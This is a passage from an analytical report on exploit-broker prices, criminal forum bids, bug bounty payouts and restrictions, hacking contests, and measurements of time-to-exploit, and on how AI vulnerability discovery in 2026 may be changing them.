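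Commissions cannot explain such a gap either. Ellis reports that Maor Shwartz, a former broker who described the trade in *Selling 0-Days to Governments and Offensive Security Companies* (2019), took 17% on sales to companies and 15% on sales to governments. The NATO Association of Canada says that another broker, known as the Grugq, took 15% on about $1 million of sales in 2012. A researcher who sells through an agent on those terms keeps 83–85% of the price. A broker that buys an exploit outright and resells it several times has no fixed commission, and its margin depends on how many customers it finds.

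Buyers usually pay for exploits in instalments, partly so that the seller does not pass the exploit to someone else. For one exploit for Flash, a browser plug-in, Hacking Team paid half up front and a quarter in each of two later months. If the later instalments depend on the exploit still working, a quick patch reduces what the seller earns without changing the advertised price.

### Why did the highest offers rise?

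Better-protected phones are the best-supported explanation for the price increases. In a 2019 talk cited by Ellis, Dowd said that taking full control of an iPhone required roughly five components in 2015 and about ten by 2019, because Apple kept adding defences that each needed their own bypass. Each component also adds maintenance costs, so a finished exploit chain could become more expensive even as finding vulnerabilities became cheaper. Bekrar also attributed the 2019 Android price increase to improved security.

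New buyers probably contributed. ForkLog attributes Zerodium's decline partly to better-funded rivals, notably Crowdfense, and partly to faster updates by Apple and Google, which shortened exploits' lives. Lawfare points out that many government agencies want hacking tools but lack the size or skills to build them. American purchasing also favours expensive exploits. DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash exploit and burn*, found that the US system relies on large contractors and demands very high accuracy, trust and stealth, while China uses shorter, decentralised contracts and keeps using exploits after they become public. Crowdfense's top offers may therefore reflect Western procurement more than the worldwide cost of breaking into a phone.

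Demand for exploits may grow again. In August 2026 a White House memo ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set up a programme through which private companies can carry out offensive cyber operations, as Cimpanu (2026) reported in *White House lets private companies carry out offensive cyber ops*. If those companies start buying exploits, prices could rise for reasons unrelated to AI. In *Look What You Made Us Patch* (2026), Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues at Google counted 90 zero-days used in attacks in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023, which does not suggest a surge in use before the memo.

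Policy can also push prices down. China's Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest whose findings go to the state, had a prize pool of $1.88 million in 2021 and about $140,000 in 2023 and 2026, according to the compilation. The pool shrank as the contest became more secretive under the police ministry, not because phones and browsers had become easy to hack.

Some of the rise in listed prices may also be advertising, since Crowdfense's entire $30 million programme of 2024 would pay for only four iPhone chains at its widely quoted top price. But listed prices can be lower than what brokers pay. When Operation Zero announced its $20 million offer, its founder said that Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably paying more than their lists showed and had not updated them, SecurityWeek reported. He had an interest in saying so, but if brokers don't update their lists, prices will appear stable even when they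 are changing.

The newest price list, from the Virginia company IRIS C2, is the least trustworthy. It advertised payouts of $10,000 to $7 million. Krebs on Security (2026) investigated the company in July and found that two convicted felons who had previously run fake intelligence companies were behind it. Its parent company had registered as a federal contractor but did not appear to hold any direct government contracts. Because IRIS C2's top figure matches Crowdfense's best iPhone offer, anyone who collected public lists automatically would record it as a second broker confirming the market price.

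### Two readings of the market in 2026

In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Ondrej Vlcek of the security company AISLE argues that high prices refute the claim that AI has made vulnerability discovery a commodity. If discovery were becoming a commodity, he says, new supply would be pushing prices down, but the highest offer rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and $7–9 million today. He argues that a flaw which a public model finds from a simple prompt is worth almost nothing to an exploit buyer, because every other user of the model can find it too, and that exclusive flaws missed by generic tools then become more valuable. AISLE sells AI tools that find vulnerabilities, so it benefits if customers believe discovery is still difficult and valuable.

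This argument relies on offers of $7 million and $9 million from 2024, which cannot show how the market responded to the much stronger models of 2026. At most, they support the earlier point that fuzzing and other automated testing did not make high-end exploits cheap. Vlcek also writes that brokers are "paying" up to $9 million, but that figure is an offer. And the price of a finished phone exploit chain could keep rising even if vulnerability discovery became a commodity.

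Claudia d'Antoine, chief executive of the vulnerability research firm Margin Research, also links an exploit's value to its exclusivity, but reaches a conclusion that is worse for exploit sellers. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) defines a half-day as a zero-day exploit for software that frontier models search so heavily that somebody else will probably find the flaw soon. A half-day is briefly as useful as any other zero-day, but then the vendor may patch the flaw or a rival may develop the same exploit.

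She expects this to change how buyers and sellers do business. Buyers usually cannot inspect an exploit before they pay, and now they must also guess how long it will keep working and whether they already own a duplicate. Some may hold off on buying because they believe AI will soon produce all the exploits they need. Sellers have to automate and deliver faster, and a lone researcher who spends months perfecting one exploit may no longer have a viable business. Supply could swing quickly between too much and too little, depending on the target and on which open models are available.

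Vlcek's and d'Antoine's accounts differ most clearly on the iPhone. Vlcek's argument implies that an exclusive chain for it should sell at a growing premium, because it is among the most hardened targets. But it is also among the most closely studied, and d'Antoine says that AI companies have hired many of the best offensive researchers and will naturally train models on the most popular targets. In the earlier price model, her prediction amounts to a higher yearly loss rate, which lowers the most a buyer would pay. Crowdfense's iPhone offer has not changed since 2024, so it supports neither account.

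d'Antoine's evidence has a different weakness from Vlcek's. She points to the steep rise in published CVE records, while conceding that it does not match the number of usable exploits one for one, and she gives no prices or measured lifetimes. Half-days could also become common without any change in the lists. Buyers could shorten contracts, hold back more of the price until later instalments, or buy replacements more often, and all of these terms are private.

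Leaked toolkits are a separate source of cheap exploits, which makes 2026 prices even harder to interpret. ForkLog describes Coruna, a set of 23 iPhone exploits forming five full chains, which probably came from a US defence contractor and later reached Chinese criminals. Another toolkit, DarkSword, leaked onto the code-sharing site GitHub in March. Either can partly replace a new exploit when the target uses an old phone. In *How Leaked Exploit Chains Fueled the Age of AI-Accelerated iOS Attacks*, Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki cite these leaks together with the new AI models as reasons to doubt that iPhone exploits are still rare and expensive. A fall in iPhone exploit prices after March 2026 could therefore come from either the leaks or AI.

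### The cheaper end

Prices on criminal forums are closer to what ordinary attackers can afford, and cheap AI vulnerability discovery should affect them sooner than it affects prices in sales to governments. The forum prices are asking prices or bids, often for an exploit that the seller will sell to other buyers too. In a 2024 case in the compilation, a seller wanted about $30,000 for non-exclusive rights to an exploit against Fortinet's remote-access software and twice that for exclusive rights.

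*Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) is an unusually careful study of one such market, a Russian forum where exploits cost between $150 and $8,000. It used regression, which separates the effects of several factors, to explain the logarithm of each price. Older exploits sold for less, but the standard severity score of the underlying flaw had no detectable effect. The seller's identity accounted for much of the variation in price, but one of the fullest models explained only about 40% of the variance. A change in the forum's average price could therefore just mean that different sellers were advertising.

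Reported bids for n-day exploits have risen. Trend Micro's *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market* (2021) found that buyers were typically willing to pay $2,000 for one, and more than $10,000 for a zero-day. The company's follow-up, TrendAI's *Old Vulnerabilities, New AI Era, Amplified Risk*, covers January 2023 to January 2026 and found that most buyers who named a price would pay $5,000 or more for an n-day exploit. Bids should have fallen if AI had made these exploits cheaper to produce, but the products buyers wanted to exploit also changed. Microsoft products dominated the requests in 2021, while Apple products accounted for 47% of them in the later period. The later study also ends before the strongest bug-finding models appeared.

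Its sale prices are harder to use. The text gives a range of $500 to $115,000 per copy, but a table lists exploits for VMware ESXi, which runs many virtual machines on one server, at over $1 million. It also gives an average of about $100,000 for Microsoft exploits, but its example advertisement lists the n-day at $10,000 and a separate zero-day at $150,000.

Buyers also cannot easily tell whether an advertised zero-day exploit exists. Kaspersky's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities* put the average asking price for remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, at around $100,000 in 2023 and 2024. That average came from just over 20 listings, and Kaspersky warned that some offers were fake or incomplete. In May 2026 Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* recorded an asking price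 of $80,000 for a zero-day in Joomla, a system for running websites. Zerodium had offered up to $100,000 for a Joomla exploit in January 2019. These two Joomla prices come from different kinds of market and cannot establish a trend, but they don't suggest that prices have collapsed.

The most recent evidence comes from the Russian security firm BI.ZONE, which studied zero-day adverts from January to October 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*, reports that 32% of the offers targeted Microsoft products and 15% targeted the website system WordPress, and that some deals closed in under six hours. Sellers claimed in only a quarter of the adverts that the exploit worked on current versions of the software. BI.ZONE did not independently confirm what the exploits could do.

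Nearly all the WordPress offers were for flaws in third-party plug-ins, and some sellers offered flaws in batches. One advert had five flaws in a single plug-in, and another had seven across extensions for subscriptions and logins. If AI had made it easier to search code that few experts had ever examined, one would expect batches like these. A patient person searching the same plug-ins could also produce them, so the useful comparison would be how often sellers offered such batches before 2026, and at what price per flaw.

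## What do bug bounty payouts show?

Many vendors publish how much they paid in bug bounties over a year, while exploit brokers do not disclose their annual payouts. But vendors set the rewards themselves, and Apple says its rewards change with its security and privacy goals. Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* says that brokers and underground markets may pay more than Google does.

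The advertised maximum can also be far more than anyone receives. The security company Sophos offers up to $80,000 for a flaw in its Windows protection software. According to Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, seven valid reports on that product in 2025 earned a total of $9,600, and none earned more than $2,000.

### Splitting the total

A programme's yearly total is the product of three numbers:

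Total paid = reports received × share accepted × average reward per accepted report

In this hypothetical programme, the total rises while the average reward falls:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Share accepted | 20% | 10% |
| Accepted reports | 200 | 400 |
| Average reward | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| Total paid | $1 million | $1.2 million |

The programme's total payouts rose 20%, but that figure doesn't show that it bought twice as many bugs at 40% less per bug, or that its staff had to reject 3,600 reports instead of 800. If each report, accepted or rejected, takes half an hour to check, the staff time needed rises from 500 hours to 2,000.

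Microsoft's figures follow a similar pattern. Microsoft (2025) reported paying $17 million to 344 researchers in the year to June 2025, and Digitpatrox's *Microsoft pays record 17 million in bounties over the last 12 months* lists 1,469 eligible reports. The next year, the company paid over $20 million to 562 researchers for 2,531 eligible reports, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. The total grew by about 18% and eligible reports by 72%, so the average reward fell from about $11,600 to $7,900.

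Part of that change came from Microsoft expanding its programme to cover flaws in open-source and third-party components. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* attributes more than 300 extra reports and over $800,000 in awards to the expansion. Without them, the average award would still have fallen by roughly a quarter, to about $8,600. eSecurity Planet describes a dramatic increase in AI-driven reports in the second half of the year. The increase is fairly good evidence that bugs have become easier to find, because the count includes only reports that Microsoft judged eligible. The lower average is harder to interpret, since Microsoft may have paid less for comparable bugs or researchers may have sent it more minor ones.

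Google's average payout per researcher moved the other way in 2025, rising 28% to about $22,900. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* announced a record total of over $17 million, up more than 40% on 2024. heise online's *Google* reports $17.1 million for 747 researchers, against $11.8 million for 660 the year before, a 13% increase in the number of paid researchers. A researcher can submit many bugs, so the average is not a price per bug.

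The total also combines very different kinds of bug reports. At an invitation-only event on cloud software in June 2025, Google paid $1.6 million for 130 reports, or about $12,300 each. At its Las Vegas event in August, it paid an average of about $4,900 per report. Holding more cloud events would raise Google's average even if no bug became harder to find.

### Higher top rewards and lower routine ones

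In October 2025 Apple doubled its top award to $2 million, for a zero-click exploit chain, and bonuses can bring the payment to more than $5 million. The maximum for a one-click chain rose from $250,000 to $1 million, while rewards fell for types of attack rarely seen in practice. Apple said that its newer defences had made exploits much harder to develop, and that it wanted research resembling the work of commercial spyware makers. By Apple's account, the increase reflects harder targets, as with brokers' offers for phone chains.

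Google made a similar change in spring 2026 and linked it to AI. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that the top Android award rose from $1 million to $1.5 million, and that the programme now favours flaws that AI tools find difficult. Chrome's base reward for a memory safety bug became $500, and researchers complained that some rewards had fallen to a tenth of their former size. A full exploit chain for Chrome still earned up to $250,000. In its announcement, quoted in Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, Google warned that payouts for individual reports might fall but said it expected the 2026 total to rise.

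This resembles the split that Pesoli and colleagues predicted between routine findings and finished exploits. But the price of routine findings fell partly because Google could now use its own AI to find bugs. In Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), the Chrome security team says it runs AI agents over the browser's code and changed the bounty to attract reports that add to what those agents find. Google also told researchers that its tools could now explain bugs and suggest fixes, so long write-ups were no longer worth much. The cut is therefore indirect evidence of AI capability, mostly Google's own, and Google would have had reason to make it even if outside researchers' costs had not changed.

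*Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Google then quadrupled the base reward for memory corruption bugs in Chrome, from $500 to $2,000, on 13 October. Google also introduced payments of up to $20,000 for bugs that let an attacker write to memory in a controlled way, and restored a $2,000 bonus for researchers who build new fuzzers. It may have raised the base reward because $500 attracted too few of the reports it wanted, or because its automated checking had made additional reports cheaper to handle. These explanations are likelier than a fourfold rise in the cost of finding a Chrome bug in under six months, during a year of rapid progress in AI bug-finding, which suggests that the base reward is a poor measure of search cost.

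What a reward covers can also change without a new dollar figure. In March 2026 Firefox's developers restricted their highest category to attacks that take control of the browser's main, unrestricted process. Attack & Defense's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) explains that graphics bugs that had counted as full escapes from the browser's sandbox, the barrier around risky code, would move to a lower category. New categories, by contrast, have no earlier prices to compare with. *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in November Google announced $250,000 for research that demonstrates full administrative control of its cloud. This award cannot extend a price series because Google had not previously priced the same achievement.

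### Why programmes restricted reports

Several bug bounty programmes limited or stopped submissions in 2026. This may be because vulnerabilities became easier to find, because false reports flooded in, or because there were too few people to check the reports. We can only sometimes tell these causes apart from the available figures.

The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its bug bounty rewards in January 2026, mainly because of false reports. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in July 2025 that only about 5% of that year's submissions had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. Before the rewards ended, he had acknowledged that even lowering them would put off some highly skilled researchers.

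Low acceptance rates are not new, though. Sophos has paid for 1,343 of the 7,091 submissions it has received since December 2017, or 19%. Duplicates and reports outside the programme's scope account for some of the rest. Fabricated reports have also become more convincing. Sophos engineers spent part of a weekend trying to reproduce one that was entirely made up. Other AI systems are as reliable as human experts, according to Lbath and colleagues. A programme's acceptance rate therefore depends heavily on who is using AI and how carefully they check its output.

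*Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program* (Rudra, 2026) reports that Google's engineers complained in March that the programme was receiving invented findings and real coding errors that hardly affected security. Google first demanded stronger proof for memory bugs in its most important projects. In April it stopped rewarding product flaws in the lower tiers, and on 1 October it stopped accepting reports of product flaws altogether. Google calls the closure temporary and promises an update in early 2027. Reports about how the software is built and distributed still earn up to $31,337.

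Apple's restriction looks more like a shortage of reviewers. In June 2026 Apple limited how many reports each researcher may have open at once, as it confirmed in August. 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings* describes a 30-day wait for researchers who reach the limit, though Apple says they can easily ask for a higher limit. Ticong (2026) notes in *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* that Apple has not disclosed the size of the limit. The programme remained open, although some people call the restriction a pause. A separate rule lets Apple stop processing a researcher's reports for 180 days after repeated ineligible submissions.

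The limit stopped some genuine reports. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) reports that Bynario, a seven-person start-up, used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS bugs in three weeks. One could have given an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac, but Bynario had reached its limit and could not report it. Apple contacted the company after the Financial Times took up the case. A count of the reports Apple received after June would therefore miss discoveries like these, even though they were becoming easier to make.

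9to5Mac also argues that Apple had been preparing for a surge in AI reports since 2025. The October 2025 changes give this some support because they introduced Target Flags, markers inside Apple's operating systems that a researcher captures to prove how much control an exploit gives. Apple can check a captured flag automatically, which saves reviewers' time. But the benefit Apple emphasised was that the flags make awards more predictable, so they don't prove that Apple foresaw the surge.

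The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in open-source software, had stopped taking new reports by the spring. SecurityWeek attributes this to an influx of AI-assisted research and says that, more widely, organisations are receiving more reports than they can handle. Even valid reports can overwhelm a volunteer project with two maintainers.

GitHub kept its bounty open, but in May it began requiring a working demonstration of each bug. In July it split the bounty into public and private schemes, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026). The Node.js project had already barred people without a record of valid reports. Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bounties for other companies, announced permanent bans for mass submission after its queue grew by 334% in three weeks. These rules show that the volume of reports had become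 a problem, but they also remove some of the evidence about what caused it.

### What the restrictions do to the number of bugs found

*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) models whether such rules help the vendors they are meant to protect. In the model, researchers and attackers race to find the same severe bugs. Requiring a deposit or a demonstration adds a cost to taking part, called friction. Researchers join until the expected payoff from searching equals this cost, so fewer join when friction is higher. Attackers don't bear this cost because they never submit reports.

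With simplified notation, the vendor's expected cost is:

Cost = *K*(*m q D* + *n w b*) + *β n e*

*K* is the chance that a severe bug remains when the software is released. There are *m* attackers, each with probability *q* of reaching the bug first and causing damage *D*. There are *n* expert researchers, each with probability *w* of reaching it first and earning bounty *b*. The last term is the cost of triage, or checking reports. It grows with the researchers' total effort, which is *n* times each one's effort *e*. The triage burden per unit of effort is *β*.

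In the main numerical example, extra friction cuts the number of researchers from about 26 to 9 while the bounty stays the same. The model measures costs in its own units.

| Triage burden *β* | Vendor's cost before | Vendor's cost after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 |
| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 |
| 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 |

The rules raise the vendor's total cost when the cost of triage is below about 0.21 and lower it when triage costs more. This threshold is higher if a successful attack does more damage. In this example, a vendor that keeps adjusting its bounty gains nothing from friction, because it can discourage reports by paying less.

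The researchers who stay have fewer rivals and search harder, so each one's chance of being the first to find a given severe bug rises from 1.7% to 2.3%. Success rates and earnings per active researcher improve, even though researchers as a group find fewer bugs and attackers find more. A rising average per researcher in bounty data could therefore mean that others have left. This explanation does not fit Google in 2025, when the number of paid researchers also rose, but departures could easily distort figures for 2026 and 2027.

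The numbers are illustrative, and the model favours critics of friction by leaving out worthless reports, which the rules exist to deter. Its example also assumes that attackers reach most bugs first. When Oyama and colleagues instead assume that attackers reach between 5% and 50% of the bugs first, the threshold falls to between 0.03 and 0.20, so the rules help more vendors. The effect is weaker still if attackers and researchers mostly look for different bugs.

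### XBOW and the ranking

In June 2025 XBOW, a start-up that builds an AI system for finding security flaws, reached first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a large bounty platform. Critics disputed the common view that this showed AI had overtaken human bug hunters, saying that the leaderboard ranked participants by reputation points, earned mainly for valid reports, and not by money. An automated system that submits many moderately serious bugs can outrank a person who finds a few very valuable ones.

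The criticism is correct about what the ranking measures, but a high position still required programmes to accept many reports. That position was therefore evidence that an AI system could find many ordinary flaws, but weak evidence that it could find difficult ones. Microsoft (2026) has since moved its own researcher rankings from points to bounty awards, starting with the annual list in July 2026. A ranking by money gives more weight to severity, but it depends on rewards that the vendor can change.

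XBOW later produced better evidence of skill on a hard target. Its researchers used an OpenAI model to build a full Chrome exploit chain in six days, and Google paid XBOW $250,000 for it, according to Cubbins (2026), in *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit*. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* reports that Google had already paid the same amount for full-chain Chrome escapes in 2025, so the payout stayed the same while the tools improved. The six-day build time is more informative than the payment, but a fair comparison would require knowing how long the 2025 chains took to build and how many attempts failed.

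### Contests with fixed targets

Hacking contests fix some conditions that bounty programmes leave open. In the best known, Pwn2Own, run by Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, the organisers announce the targets and prizes in advance, and entrants attack fully updated products in front of judges. The published results list what each successful entry earned. Unlike the prices on a broker's list, these are real payments for specified achievements.

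Payout totals need to be split by type of target. Pwn2Own's organisers report paying just over $1 million for 28 zero-days in Berlin in May 2025, and about the same for 73 in Ireland that October. The average fell from roughly $39,000 to $14,000, but this doesn't show that exploits lost value, because the targets were different. The Berlin contest featured browsers, servers and software for running virtual machines, while the Irish one included printers and home-network devices. A useful series would track payouts for a single category, such as a full escape from a virtual machine, through successive contests with the same rules.

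Pwn2Own's organisers set its prizes, so changes in AI capability should appear first in how many entrants succeed at an unchanged prize. There are few such observations, because each category usually comes up once a year and the schedule limits the number of attempts. Entrants may also save bugs for the contest, or lose an entry when a vendor patches the flaw just beforehand.

Google's kernelCTF provides more frequent observations. It pays for exploits against specified versions of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Entrants break into a machine that Google runs and retrieve a secret text, or flag, as proof. New versions appear regularly, and Google pays the first valid submission for each one. The target, the standard of proof and the date of each claim are public, so the program comes close to Schechter's standing reward.

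However, the speed of claims is misleading. Teams often have an exploit ready before a new version goes live, and in 2025 they raced to submit within seconds of the opening. A claim that fast shows that a team already had a working exploit and a quick submission script, but not how long the exploit took to build. The programme also accepts n-day exploits, so quick claims need not reflect faster discovery. The most useful figures would be the number of distinct zero-day exploits submitted for each version, including those that lost the race, and how often a version went unclaimed while the reward stayed constant.

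## Are attacks following disclosure faster?

Published measurements of time-to-exploit disagree. According to Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, the average fell below zero in 2024 and further in 2025, which would mean attacks now come before patches. A study of the KEV catalogue found no change since 2022. Both results can be correct, because the analysts started counting on different days, included different vulnerabilities and averaged them differently.

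### How the method changes the answer

Analysts can measure time-to-exploit from the patch or from the CVE record. Suppose a vendor releases a patch on 1 March, attackers use the bug on 8 March and the CVE record appears on 15 March. Measured from the patch, the time-to-exploit is seven days, and from the record it is minus seven days.

The date of the first attack is often an estimate. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* reports that many victims and vendors never disclose that date, or give only a month or a quarter. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its zero-day counts may change as investigators discover past attacks.

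The mean and median lag can even have opposite signs. If four vulnerabilities have lags of −60, 2, 5 and 10 days, the mean is about −11 days and the median is 3.5 days. Three of the four attacks came after the patch, but the one early attack makes the mean negative. Long secret campaigns can distort real averages in the same way. Lbath and colleagues cite an older finding that zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure. Adding one attack that began 312 days before disclosure to a sample of a hundred lowers the mean by about three days and hardly changes the median.

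Slow attacks cause the opposite problem. Lags of 5, 60 and 400 days have a mean of 155 days, but an analyst who stops observing at day 90 sees only the first two and calculates a mean of 32.5. As with secret lifetimes, the newest cases are the least complete, so a series that runs up to the present tends to fall at the end even if attackers have not changed. Analysts can correct for this by giving every vulnerability the same follow-up period, but then they must wait for that period to pass.

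Researchers can also group vulnerabilities by the date of the first attack instead of the date of disclosure. They then don't have to wait for attacks on recently disclosed bugs, but each group mixes new bugs with very old ones. If vendors suddenly disclose many more bugs, attackers will have more recent ones to choose from, and the typical lag between disclosure and first attack can fall even if attackers take as long as before to exploit any particular bug.

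### Mandiant's falling average

Mandiant counts from the patch's release and reports a mean. The figures below come from SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*, the security company Duo, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

| Period | Mean time-to-exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
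| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

*M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual report (Kutscher, 2026), concludes from the last figure that exploitation "is routinely occurring before a patch is even released". This was already true several years earlier. Zero-days made up 61% of Mandiant's sample for 2020 to early 2021 and 62% for 2021–22. If more than half of the attacks came before the patch, the median lag was already negative, even though the mean was 44 days in the first period and 32 in the second. The typical case therefore did not change when the mean fell below zero in 2024.

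The fall from 44 to 32 days is fairly good evidence that attackers became faster, because the share of zero-days hardly changed. The fall from 32 to 5 days is harder to interpret, because a larger share of zero-days would lower the mean even if attackers used each kind of bug as quickly as before. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum, reports that 97 of the 138 vulnerabilities in the 2023 sample (70%) were zero-days.

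A rough calculation suggests that this is only part of the explanation. The share of n-days fell by about eight percentage points. For that alone to cut the mean by 27 days, the average n-day lag would have to exceed the average zero-day lag by about 330 days. Given the earlier mean of 32 days, attackers would have taken nearly eight months after the patch to exploit the average n-day. That seems too slow for vulnerabilities serious enough to reach Mandiant's investigators. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that attackers also became quicker to use n-days.

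Slow attacks had less time to appear in the 2025 estimate than in the 2023 one. Mandiant published its 2023 analysis in October 2024, so attackers had up to ten months to first exploit a bug patched in December 2023. The report with the 2025 estimate came out in March 2026, about three months after the December 2025 patches. Later attacks may raise the mean from −7, although newly discovered zero-day attacks would lower it.

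AI cannot explain most of this decline. The mean fell by 70 days, and 58 days of that drop occurred by 2023, before AI systems based on language models were finding vulnerabilities in real software. Kutscher also writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. The report links the negative average to espionage groups that attack routers and remote-access devices, where ordinary security software cannot run.

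### No acceleration in the KEV catalogue

Lbath and colleagues measure the time from the CVE record to the day CISA lists the vulnerability in the KEV catalogue. To make the years comparable, they include only vulnerabilities that CISA listed within 90 days and whose records have at least 104 days of follow-up. The median was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no trend. CISA listed 24–30% of each year's entries on or before the day of the CVE record, also with no trend.

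Public exploit code did not appear sooner either. In three collections of published exploits, the median delay between the CVE record and the exploit was 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025 and 5 days in 2026. The people who publish exploits may be struggling to keep up with the growing number of CVE records. The delay is weak evidence of how quickly criminals obtain exploits, because they have no reason to publish the ones an AI writes for them.

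This design removes the bias from unequal follow-up, but it misses some ways attackers could improve. If they exploited twice as many new vulnerabilities with the same delays, the median would not change. It could even rise if they got faster at exploiting bugs that used to take them more than 90 days. Suppose the sample contains lags of 1, 3 and 5 days, with a median of 3. If attackers then cut the lag for two other bugs from 200 days to 40 and 60, both bugs enter the sample and the median rises to 5.

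A median of a few days also can't fall much further. Cutting the time to write an exploit from two days to three hours would matter to defenders, but the time CISA takes to confirm an attack could easily hide the difference. The catalogue is also incomplete. The security company VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable machines to attract attackers, who used 61 newly exploited vulnerabilities against them in the first half of 2026. CISA had listed only 12 of these when VulnCheck published the results in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026).

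Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* seems to contradict the finding of no trend. Rapid7, which sells security services, reports that the median time to a KEV listing fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5, apparently between 2024 and 2025. Means so far above the medians indicate that a minority of vulnerabilities were listed very late, and the 90-day limit used by Lbath and colleagues excludes such listings. Vulnerabilities from 2025 had also had less time to be listed late, so at least part of the decline could come from their shorter follow-up.

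### What changed in the first half of 2026

VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities is much broader than CISA's. Garrity reports that the median time from CVE publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the share of vulnerabilities exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%, which on its own would suggest that attacks were coming later.

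The counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) help explain this. For each period, the first row includes two vulnerabilities that had no published CVE record.

| First evidence of exploitation | 2025, full year | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
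| More than a year after | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

VulnCheck groups vulnerabilities by when somebody first saw an attack, so the sample includes bugs that had been public for years. The share that attackers exploited within a month of publication (the first two rows combined) barely moved, from 38% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. The median fell because very old bugs made up less of the total and bugs between one month and one year old made up more. Because far more CVE records appeared in 2026, the sample would probably have shifted toward recent bugs even if attackers worked at the same speed.

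The second row shows that VulnCheck recorded almost as many vulnerabilities with a lag of 1 to 31 days in the first half of 2026 as in the whole of 2025. Attackers may be turning new disclosures into exploits more often, or organisations may have begun to publish CVE records sooner, which would move the same attacks from the first row to the second. When VulnCheck groups vulnerabilities by publication date instead, about 200 from the first half of 2026 were attacked within 31 days, close to the 196 and 194 it gives for 2024 and 2025.

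The drop in the share exploited by the day of publication looks less meaningful when 2024 is included. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) gives 23.6% for that year, so the first half of 2026 was close to normal and 2025 was unusually high. The share also depends on who issues the CVE records. VulnCheck published the records for 34 of the 495 vulnerabilities, and when an organisation issues a record because it has already seen an attack, the lag is zero or negative.

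Garrity also checked whether attackers favour bugs that AI helped find. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such vulnerabilities, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities published in that half-year. He concludes that the effect of AI has been "real but modest". His data end in June, only about two months after Anthropic first gave selected firms access to Claude Mythos Preview.

### Google's count of exploited vulnerabilities

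Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, found that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation. Its main evidence is a count of vulnerabilities, not an average time from disclosure to exploitation. The Record (2026) reports that Google counted 141 vulnerabilities both disclosed and exploited from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Mascellino (2026) gives the monthly averages in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*.

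| Exploited vulnerabilities per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days (the remainder) | 2.5 | 7 |
| Total | 10.5 | 18 |

N-days nearly tripled and account for about 60% of the increase. Google thinks attackers may be using AI to compare software versions and study patches, because this is easier than discovering new zero-days. It has not directly measured how often they do so.

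Zero-days rose less, and most of that rise came in a single month. Google counted 22 in August, and its figures imply an average of about nine a month from January to July. The August jump could be due to chance or a few busy groups. Only Google's series extends past mid-July, and it ends in August, so the other studies cannot confirm the jump or rule it out.

Google's results are compatible with the flat median in the KEV catalogue if attackers are exploiting more new vulnerabilities at roughly the same speed. VulnCheck's count of lags between 1 and 31 days also suggests this. VulnCheck's total rose by only 10% on the previous six months, far less than Google's, but its catalogue is several times larger and includes old bugs. One third of its entries for the half-year affect website systems such as WordPress and their plug-ins, so a change in attacks on business software would affect its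 total less.

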